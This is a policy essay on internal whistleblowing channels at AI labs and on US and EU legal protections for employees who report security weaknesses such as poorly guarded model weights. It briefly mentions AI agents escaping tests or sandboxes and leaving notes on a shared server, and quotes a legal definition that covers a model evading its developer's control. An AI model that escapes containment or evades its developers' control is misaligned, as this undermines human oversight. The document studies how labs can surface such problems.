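If a lab has a single place to report, nobody has to guess where to go and reports are less likely to get lost. But some employees will trust a manager, and others only an outside line. OpenAI lists at least six routes for reporting misconduct. The best arrangement is probably several routes that feed one register. A manager who hears a serious warning would then have to enter it in the register and give the employee the entry number. If employees say they reported something and it isn't in the register, the intake has failed.

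For *AI Companies*, AIWI interviewed current and former lab insiders and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. Some suspected it was a trap. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when somebody took the training on whistleblowing. AIWI gives no figures, and people who talk to a whistleblowing group may be warier than their colleagues. But a lab can easily fix the training problem by requiring everyone to take the course, so that attendance reveals nothing about any one employee.

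The form should only require employees to state what is exposed, what they saw, how urgent the problem is and whether the lab may ask them questions. Employees who have to prove their case before submitting it may give up.

### Anonymous or confidential

Nobody at the company learns who filed an anonymous report, while one person knows who filed a confidential report and keeps the name from everyone else. Anonymity protects better against retaliation, but an investigator can't go to the reporter and ask to see the problem. Two-way messaging solves much of this. OpenAI's reporting line allows it, and the company says it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter.

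Software can't fully protect the anonymity of someone who reports a security problem, because the details of the warning can identify them. If only six engineers can see a server, a detailed report about it has six possible authors. Whoever receives the report should rewrite it before passing it on, and can hide its origin by checking several servers at once. The lab should also get the reporter's consent before sharing anything that could identify them. AIWI found this requirement in OpenAI's policy only in the appendix for the European Union.

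A lab should worry if the team concerned starts asking who complained, or if reports come mainly from people who have already resigned.

### Sorting reports and setting deadlines

Compliance staff know how to handle a report discreetly but usually can't tell whether a flaw is serious. A security engineer can, but may have built the system. It makes sense for one of each to triage the reports together, as long as the engineer comes from another team.

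The people who receive warnings should sort them by what the lab could lose and how soon, and leave it to the investigation to establish whether the reporter is right. Otherwise a serious warning with incomplete evidence will wait behind minor problems with good evidence. The table lists suggested deadlines, which a lab would need to adjust to its size.

| Severity | Example | First action | Decision |
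|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Someone is copying weights out of the network | Within 30 minutes, by on-call staff | The same day |
| High | Hundreds of employees can open a password that gives access to weights | One working day | One week |
| Medium | Staff have modified an internal tool that nobody has reviewed since | Two working days | 30 days |
| Low | Too many people can read notes on an abandoned project | One week | 90 days |

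A nearby event should override the table. If a report concerns a test that starts on Thursday, a decision the following week is useless.

Investigators may object to fixed deadlines because a hard case can take months and a rushed answer may be wrong. The lab can address this by setting a deadline only for deciding what to do in the meantime. For example, it can switch off a shared account within a day and still take six weeks to find out who used it.

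Delay is an obvious sign of trouble, but so is rating nearly every case "medium", though it is harder to notice. It suggests that the people sorting reports are avoiding both the work of handling an emergency and the embarrassment of dismissing someone's report.

### Choosing the investigator

An employee from another part of the lab can usually start investigating a warning at once, already has access to the systems and knows how they fit together. An outside firm costs more and needs time to learn the systems, but its staff don't depend on anyone at the lab for promotion. An insider is good enough for most cases, provided they don't report to anyone who built the system, would have to pay for the repair or has already accepted the risk.

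Company lawyers are a poor choice to run the channel. The National Whistleblower Center, quoted by AIWI, warns that these lawyers have to act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI for a similar reason: the legal team that ran its channel would also have to defend the company. A month later, OpenAI revised its policy to put the compliance team in charge. AIWI considered this an improvement but could not tell how independent that team was of the lawyers and executives.

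Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer probably understands the RSP better than any compliance specialist, but would be examining whether a policy they oversee had failed. Reports about the officer go to the president, which helps when someone accuses the officer personally, but not when someone reports that the safeguards the officer approved are too weak.

The hardest case is a lab that puts the same executive in charge of products and security, as OpenAI reportedly did with Sottiaux. No investigator who works under that executive is independent in deciding whether security should delay a product. In that case, a committee of directors should appoint the investigator and receive the findings directly.

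An investigation that wasn't independent often looks thorough in its written report. Signs of this problem are that nobody contacted the person who raised the warning and that the conclusion repeats what the team said at the start.

### Answering the reporter and hearing an appeal

Lawyers tend to prefer a short answer: the lab has looked into the matter and closed it. This protects the privacy of anyone accused and avoids creating a description of a weakness that the lab hasn't repaired. But the reporter already knows about the weakness, so a fuller answer gives away little, and it lets the reporter correct a mistake. Here is an invented example:

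> On 4 March you reported that a shared account could read the new model's storage. We rated this high. An engineer from another team confirmed it, and we changed the password on 5 March. The CISO has decided to keep the account until 2 April because replacing it now would delay a test, and has signed a risk acceptance that expires on that date. We could not check for misuse before February because the logs no longer exist. If you think we have missed something, you can ask by 20 March for a second review by the head of internal audit, who took no part in the first.

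The reporter may still think that 2 April is too late, but now knows who decided, why, and how to challenge the decision.

OpenAI's policy doesn't offer such a challenge, and AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy doesn't mention one. The case against an appeal is that OpenAI can't satisfy everyone, as its policy acknowledges, and a determined employee could keep a settled question open for months. A lab can prevent this by allowing only one appeal, and only on the grounds that the first review overlooked evidence or the reviewer had a conflict of interest. Without an appeal, an employee who believes the investigator misunderstood the problem has to drop it or take it outside the lab. If no appeal ever changes a result, staff will soon stop appealing.

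### Reporting to the board

Directors can receive totals or a list of cases. Totals take five minutes to read and keep names confidential, but a figure such as "14 reports, 12 closed" could hide an unfixed flaw that exposes the model weights. The board should get one line on each serious case, stating how old it is and who is responsible for deciding it. For the other cases, it should get totals.

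SB 53's quarterly report works for finding patterns, such as three complaints about the same internal tool, but it is too slow for high-severity cases. The head of the channel should be able to take those to a director the same day, and should also meet the directors regularly without other executives in the room. Directors should ask about any quarter with no reports, because it may mean that nobody trusts the channel.

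### How nuclear engineers and pilots report

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, has a procedure for employees who disagree with one of the agency's technical positions. Under its Management Directive 10.159, an employee who has tried to settle the matter informally can file a differing professional opinion. A manager appoints a panel of people who weren't involved, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel writes a report, a senior official decides, and the employee can appeal to a higher-ranking one.

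Michael Peck, an NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should not run until its owner showed it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and then his appeal in 2014, but it gave him written reasons and released the documents, so other engineers could examine them.

Employees have reason to use such a procedure because the agency must answer them and they have some influence over who judges the question. Using it still carries risk because they must give their names. The NRC's own 2014 study found that some employees who had used its dissent procedures believed their careers had suffered.

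Aviation solved a different problem, which was getting safety warnings from one airline to another. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics put their names on the reports they send to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, so that analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then remove the identifying details and return that part of the form to the sender.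 NASA publishes the anonymised reports in a database and the most useful lessons in a monthly bulletin. The system has received more than two million reports.

Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. If they report within ten days, the FAA generally won't penalise them for an unintentional violation, as long as it involved no crime or accident and their recent record is clean.

A lab could copy that incentive by not punishing honest mistakes that are promptly reported. The engineer who put a password into a script is the first person able to report it, and will be more willing to do so without the threat of punishment. The labs could also send reports to a neutral collector that they share. Anthropic began looking for escapes in its own tests only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and a confidential bulletin about agents leaving notes on a shared server might have prompted several labs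 to look in June. The labs would have to trust the collector with descriptions of their weaknesses, which was easier for airlines because they seldom compete on safety secrets.

### Evidence that channels help

The largest study of ordinary corporate channels is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* by Stubben and Welch (2020). It covers nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, all NAVEX customers. AIWI notes that companies whose employees reported more had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were lower.

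According to the researchers' 2018 article in *Harvard Business Review*, based on an earlier version of the study, companies whose use of the channel was one standard deviation above average had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements over the following three years. If use follows a bell curve, a company at that level receives more reports than about five in six other companies.

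This is a correlation. A company with decent managers may get more reports because staff trust them, and fewer lawsuits because they behave well, without the channel causing either. But companies with more wrongdoing should also receive more reports, which would link frequent reporting to more lawsuits. Frequent reporting still went with fewer lawsuits, so it's harder to treat a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company. Lawsuits and fines are poor measures of model weight theft, though, and every company in the sample had bought a reporting system, so the study can't compare having one with having none.

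AIWI cites research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal laws. By itself, this doesn't show that reporting inside is more dangerous, because most people report inside first. About three-quarters of the people who won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission in its 2021 report had done so. Award winners and people in retaliation cases aren't directly comparable, but reporting inside may still be somewhat more dangerous, because a company can't punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator that it doesn't know about. This is a good argument for anonymity inside the lab too, and for seeing a lawyer before making a serious accusation.

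### Secrecy and the people who could see a weakness

OpenAI's staff complained that too many people could read the company's code, according to the Reuters story. Restricting access is the right response, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice something wrong. The employees knew the repository was too open because they had access to it themselves. If only eight people can see a project, and all eight report to the executive who wants it finished, a warning is much less likely.

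Secrecy also affects how companies regard the people who report. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their reporting policies, it received a cease-and-desist letter from one company, which the article doesn't name. Trade secrets are a reasonable concern for the contents of a report, but not for the policy, which only describes how to make one.

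OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how a search for a leak can discourage other staff. On 1 September, The Information published design details of OpenAI's Astra model. Within weeks, OpenAI's global security investigations team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, of leaking the details. Balesni and Korbak had exchanged messages with Greenblatt on Signal, some of them set to disappear.

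Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. A lab has to investigate when its model designs appear in the press, and disappearing messages understandably make investigators suspicious. But Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, though the fear would be natural even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers.

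OpenAI's policy makes this worse by listing Global Security Investigations among the places where staff can report misconduct. An employee reading the list after October would see that one of the suggested recipients might also ask for their phone. The lab should have different people receive reports and investigate leaks, and the leak investigators should have no access to the reporting system. Before they question anyone with an open report, the head of the reporting channel should check that the leak inquiry has a separate basis. This check wouldn't protect anonymous reporters, because the head wouldn't know who they are, which is one reason to offer confidential reporting as well.

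Cleared recipients for warnings can partly make up for how few people can see a restricted project. For each such project, the lab names at least two people outside it who may see enough to judge a warning, and tells everyone on the project who they are. They should be senior enough to reach the CISO or a director without asking permission, and the lab should replace them every year or two so that they don't become part of the team. An employee can then describe the full problem without deciding alone what is safe to reveal. Each extra person with access adds some risk of a leak, but two people are a small addition to a project of 50.

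Some recipients could come from outside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, the nonprofit that had also examined OpenAI's breach, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

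METR's job is to assess risk, and nobody has announced that it will take reports from individual employees. The day before the announcement, though, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be close to taking such reports. METR's arrangement with Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, so an employee worried about how Anthropic guards its architecture would need someone inside the company who is cleared to hear the concern.

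The lab should write down which subjects staff may discuss with any outside recipient, on which systems, and whom to ask when they are unsure. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules like these for dealing with auditors.

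## Reporting outside the company: what the law protects

An outside assessor or a cleared colleague can listen to a warning but can't make the lab fix the problem. An employee who has tried every internal channel may turn to a government official. Whether the lab can legally fire them for doing so depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell.

A hypothetical engineer in San Francisco helps run the storage that holds a large lab's model weights. She has found that a criminal who took over one colleague's log-in could copy the weights. She has told her manager, the CISO and the board. The CISO has signed a risk acceptance for the next six months. As far as anyone knows, nobody has stolen anything.

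The table shows what she could expect under four sets of rules. The last column describes the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Congress has not passed.

| Question | SB 53, on catastrophic risk | California's general law | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover her? | Probably, because she works on security | Yes | Probably not, unless she works in the EU | Yes |
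| Does it cover this report? | Only if a theft could lead to mass harm of certain kinds | Only if the weakness breaks a law | Probably, because the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity | Yes |
| Whom may she tell? | The state attorney general, a federal authority, some people in the company | A government agency, some people in the company | The company, national authorities or EU bodies | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, some people in the company |
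| What must she prove about a dismissal? | That her report contributed to it | That her report contributed to it | That she reported and then suffered harm | That her report contributed to it |
| What could she get? | Damages and a court order | Damages and a court order | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Her job, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

The EU directive protects people who go public in a few situations. None of the other three covers a disclosure to a newspaper.

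### SB 53

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. These include unauthorised access to model weights that results in death, injury, or property damage or loss. The engineer's job includes preventing such access, so she has a good argument that she qualifies. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one would include only the safety team or part of it. A court may have to decide. Contractors don't qualify on either reading, although labs often hire them to test models.

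Her employer must also be a frontier developer, which under SB 53 means a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500m. On 26 January 2026 the institute knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. That list is probably too short by now, because labs have trained more models since. Google, Meta and Anthropic all have annual revenue far above $500m, so the only doubt is how much computing power they used in training, which labs rarely disclose. An employee can check whether the lab has published a safety framework under SB 53, because a lab that has done so can hardly deny that the law applies to it.

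It is harder to establish that SB 53 covers what the engineer wants to report. She needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

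- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a terrorist group could use the stolen model to make a pathogen, the engineer's report may meet this definition. The institute reads the law as excluding attacks that a human directs, however large, so a report that a criminal gang could direct the model to attack hospitals would not meet it. Nor would a report that a foreign competitor had copied the weights to catch up. The weights may be worth more than $1bn, but a model that has only been copied has done none of the three things on the list.

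SB 53 is simpler when a theft has already caused harm. The company must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has failed to do so can tell the authorities. But the law doesn't separately protect a warning that such an incident might happen, so the engineer would have a clearer right to speak after a harmful theft than before one.

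The engineer's best approach is probably to look for a commitment the company has broken. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must also not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages that risk. Breaching either duty is illegal, and any employee can report a breach to the government without estimating deaths or damage. If the company promises in its framework that only named individuals can read the weights, and the engineer knows that a shared account can read them too, she has a violation to report. She should compare the framework with what she knows before she contacts anyone. A vague framework makes violations harder to identify, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

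If the lab retaliates, the employee can sue for damages and ask the court for an order against it. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower rules, an amount that a lab with $500m in annual revenue takes in every 11 minutes or less. Other violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1m.

SB 53 also sets a lower standard for using the internal anonymous channel (good faith) than for protection from retaliation (reasonable cause). An employee who reports honestly on thin evidence and is then identified may have used the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

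### General law in California and other states

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who report a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency or to a person in the company with the authority to correct it. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The section also forbids company policies that prevent such reports. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, published before SB 53 passed, described the section as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier labs.

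This section of the law doesn't protect someone who reports a danger when no law has been broken. To be protected, an engineer needs to find a legal duty that the lab has breached. The lab may have promised customers, investors or a government department a certain level of security, and a false promise could break consumer, securities or procurement law.

A new security duty for companies would also give employees something they could lawfully report. In September 2026 two senators introduced S. 5601, a bill that would require companies with large Pentagon AI contracts to report how they control access, manage insider threats and prevent the theft of model weights, and to recertify this information at least every 90 days (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). The bill is not about whistleblowers, but if it passed and the engineer's lab certified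 strict access controls that it did not have, she could report that the lab had made a false statement to the government, not just that its security was weak.

Some states already protect people who report a danger even if it doesn't violate any law. In Illinois, an employee must believe in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or to public health or safety, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). New York's general whistleblower law also covers dangers, and LawAI notes that it includes contractors and that significant harm to even one person can be enough.

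New York and Illinois also have new laws for frontier developers, but these may not give employees extra protection. New York's RAISE Act mainly concerns what developers must publish and report, so an employee there would rely on the general labour law. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes Illinois' SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models and mentions no whistleblower clause.

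### Federal law and trade secrets

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has passed laws for particular industries and subjects. These protect a railway worker or a food-packing worker who reports a safety violation, but usually not an AI engineer. Courts may also forbid a dismissal that violates a clear public policy of the state, though LawAI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict when this will apply.

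Securities law is more protective. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. A company can break the rule by imposing an agreement that restricts such reports, even if it never enforces it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18m penalty, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

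The rule would help the engineer only if her report concerned securities. A lab may have misled investors if it told them its weights were safe when its CISO had signed a document acknowledging that they weren't. A lab that admits its weaknesses, as Anthropic has, is less likely to have misled them. A judge dismissed the first complaint by Attaullah Baig, the former WhatsApp security head, because it did not adequately connect his reports to the SEC's rules.

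The engineer would also need to contact the SEC in writing before the lab retaliated. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's whistleblower programme, does not protect people from retaliation if they have reported only inside their company.

A detailed report about model weights may contain trade secrets. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. They must disclose it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", as LawAI quotes the statute. The engineer should therefore work out which law the lab may have broken before she hands over anything technical. The immunity doesn't prevent the lab from firing her, and it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists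 or to researchers at other companies.

An employee can describe most weaknesses without disclosing a trade secret. An official needs to know that one stolen log-in would be enough to copy the weights, but not how the model works.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act directly requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A lab that protects its model weights poorly may therefore be breaking the law even if no one has stolen them.

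Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It covers employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants. The Institute for Law & AI notes that, unlike SB 53, it also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. People who report must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can go to an authority without first reporting inside the company. They can go public if the authority doesn't act in time, or if they have reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

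The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with the office. If someone reports that a provider's model weights are badly protected, the Commission can demand documents from the provider and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

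But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and a court in California is unlikely to apply Irish or French employment law to the dismissal of an engineer in San Francisco. She could use the AI Office's tool, but she might have no protection if the lab found out. The American immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't mention foreign officials either. A colleague in Dublin who reported the same weakness would be much better protected. Even so, the protection for AI Act reports is only a few months old, and it isn't yet clear what courts will accept as adequate cybersecurity.

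### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

The U.S. Senate bill would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability", which it defines as a failure or lapse in security that could allow someone to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. The engineer's report meets this definition. She would not have to show that anyone might die or that the lab had broken a law. Even if she was wrong, she would be protected as long as her belief was reasonable.

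Emerging AI technology includes only systems at or above the state of the art when the vulnerability exists, so the weights of an older model may not count. A stolen training method might not count either, because it isn't itself a system that performs at a certain level.

A sandbox that a model can escape from also fits the first category poorly, since nobody is acquiring the technology. An employee who reported one would probably have to rely on the bill's other category, an "AI violation", which includes breaches of federal law related to AI and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach as an example. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the breach and told a government body.

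The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This is a much lower threshold than SB 53's, which is 50 people or $1bn. The danger still has to be specific, so a general complaint that the lab doesn't take security seriously would probably fail.

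The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone who works for the company and has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. A director might not count as someone who works for the company, so it would be safer for the engineer to send her warning to the CISO as well as the board.

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. If the engineer earned $400,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work, her lost pay would be $600,000, so the lab would owe her $1.2m before interest and other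 damages.

It is less certain what would happen to her equity. If she had also lost $3m in unvested shares, a court might include them in her compensation or consider their value too speculative, especially if the company was private. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a sentence that explicitly treats cancelling equity as retaliation. They also want Congress to forbid companies from imposing agreements that silence staff, as Rule 21F-17 does, and to protect outside testers whom the lab doesn't pay. The bill would prevent labs from using contracts to take away employees' rights or force them into arbitration, but that mainly helps employees after they have spoken up.

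The bill also leaves a gap around trade secrets. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and it doesn't extend the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act. If the engineer gave an official a document that contained trade secrets and described a weakness that broke no law, the lab could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. A court might reject this argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

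### Where the federal bills stand

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from his office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the responsible committee to support the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It had not passed as of 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

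In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress normally passes every year. The House passed its version of the bill in July, but a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed 50–46, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) reported in September. The amendment therefore could not have had a floor vote by then, but negotiators from the two chambers could still add it to the final text.

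Lawmakers had not finished the defence bill by the beginning of December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain in mid-November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still trying to attach rules on chip exports. A few days later, a headline published with Defense Daily's *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote* described support for the bill as tenuous. An employee deciding whether to speak in December 2026 should assume that neither the amendment nor Grassley's bill protects them.

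Both proposals expire in early January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass them. Supporters would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Three of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, which should help, although Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. It grew out of a larger draft that contained whistleblower protections, but lawmakers split that draft into separate bills, so employees can't assume that the FRONTIER Act includes those protections. In September, the office of Lori Trahan, one of the Act's authors, said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena,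 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan has since been reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws. Employees in California could lose protection if the final bill overrode SB 53 without replacing its whistleblower rules.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An employee who has a right to report may still struggle to prove why the company dismissed them. Executives rarely write down that they are punishing someone for a report, and the company controls most of the relevant documents. The company can usually find another reason for the dismissal, because engineers at a lab handle confidential material every day under strict rules, and a thorough search of their files may well turn up a breach.

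OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, an allegation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

The timing is consistent with retaliation, but doesn't prove it. A court would want to know when OpenAI first heard the accusation, who investigated it, and whether the people who decided to dismiss her knew about her objections. It could also compare her treatment with that of other managers accused of similar conduct. The public has none of this information. She was also objecting to a product, not reporting a security weakness, so a whistleblower law would not automatically protect her even if she proved that her objections led to the dismissal.

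The result of such a case can depend on who has to prove what. Suppose the engineer reports the lab to the attorney general, and the lab then fires her for sending a work file to her home computer. A judge thinks the report played some part but is 65 per cent sure that the lab would have fired her for the file anyway. If the engineer has to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not reported the lab, she loses.

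Under California law she has to prove only that the report was a contributing factor. The lab must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law sets no percentage for this standard, but 65 per cent is probably too low, so on the same facts she would probably win. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply similar rules, borrowed from the law that protects airline workers, to complaints at the Department of Labor. It doesn't explicitly extend them to cases that move to court, but Congress could easily correct that omission.

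The EU directive requires employees to prove even less. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified reasons.

None of these rules helps much if the company can credibly claim that it didn't know about the report. Anonymity is a disadvantage here, because if the company guesses who sent the report and gives another reason for dismissing that person, the employee will find it harder to prove that it knew. Employees should keep the receipt or case number from their report, and ask a lawyer whether to tell the company about it.

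### Objections to stronger protection

The most serious objection to whistleblower protection is that it could expose secrets. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a lab could get a competitor's weights by hiring someone who claimed to be a whistleblower. Public disclosure could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous capability. Grassley's bill largely avoids these risks by protecting only reports made to officials, Congress and certain people inside the company.

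Officials can also leak information or lose it to hackers. An agency with detailed reports on every frontier lab's defences would be an attractive target for the same intelligence services that want the model weights. LawAI suggests a formal reporting process, preferably at an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI. The agency could ask for a short summary first and have a specialist collect the technical details in person. Grassley's bill does not create such a process.

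Employers may also worry about opportunistic claims. An engineer who expects to lose her job for poor work could report a minor weakness first, and the company might then hesitate to dismiss her. She would need a reasonable belief to be protected, and the company could still dismiss her if it had good evidence of poor work. But the "clear and convincing" standard is meant to be demanding, so a manager with poor records could lose a case over a justified dismissal. The lab can reduce this risk by recording performance problems when they occur.

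Weak but honest reports also take up officials' time. A researcher may misunderstand how a system works and report a weakness that doesn't exist. The law should still protect the researcher if the mistake was reasonable, because employees who fear being wrong will wait until they are certain, and by then somebody may have copied the weights.

The cost to companies is probably modest. LawAI considers whistleblower laws minimally burdensome and easy to enforce, since a company that doesn't retaliate has little to do. But even a company that has done nothing wrong may have to pay lawyers and hand over documents. Grassley's bill applies to employers of any size, and a start-up would feel these costs more than Google. The bill offers no rewards, which may limit the costs because employees have no prospect of a bounty for a weak claim.

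### What officials can do with a report

Even complete protection from retaliation would not fix the security weakness an employee reports. Under SB 53, companies send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no clear power to make a lab change anything. Employees can report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, who has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

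The officials also need the expertise to understand the reports they receive. Suppose the engineer calls the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Its staff are supposed to refer her to the appropriate authority, but there may not be one. If an investigator asks the lab about the storage, the lab can produce the signed risk acceptance and say that its experts considered the matter. An investigator without technical help will struggle to challenge that. The institute recommends that both state offices get access to specialists and work together.

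The federal government has mostly relied on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for labs to give agencies access to advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Mondaq notes that the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Testing a model before release wouldn't reveal who can copy its weights.

The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess the labs. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. A log-in that somebody might misuse probably doesn't pose an imminent risk. The outside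 assessments would be more useful to the engineer, because an assessor could examine the storage long before an emergency.

Until officials have such powers, she should choose a recipient who can act on the particular facts. The attorney general can act if the lab has broken its published framework, and the SEC can act if it has misled investors. If she sees signs that someone is stealing the weights now, the FBI can investigate under existing laws on trade-secret theft and economic espionage. She should speak to a lawyer before contacting any of them, and the trade-secret immunity allows her to show that lawyer confidential material if she suspects a violation.

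If the weakness is dangerous but breaks no law, a member of Congress may be the most useful person to tell. Democrats have indicated that their oversight in the new Congress will include how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. A committee can question executives and subpoena documents, including a risk acceptance, but it can't order a repair. It isn't clear that current law would protect the engineer if she approached a member on her own, though Grassley's bill would.

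## How to tell whether leadership listens

To judge a lab's leadership, a director, auditor or regulator needs to know what executives usually do with security warnings, including the many that never become news. Investigating one engineer's report shows only how the lab treated that warning.

### Why press reports can't give a rate

Take two invented labs that receive the same number of warnings.

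| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in a year | 200 | 200 |
| Warnings that executives ignore | 20 | 100 |
| Share of the ignored warnings that reach the press | 20% | 4% |
| Press stories | 4 | 4 |

Lab B's executives ignore five times as many warnings as Lab A's, but its staff are more afraid to talk to reporters, so the two labs get the same number of news stories. If Lab B's staff became a little less afraid and 8 per cent of the ignored warnings reached the press, the number of stories about Lab B would double even though its executives behaved the same way.

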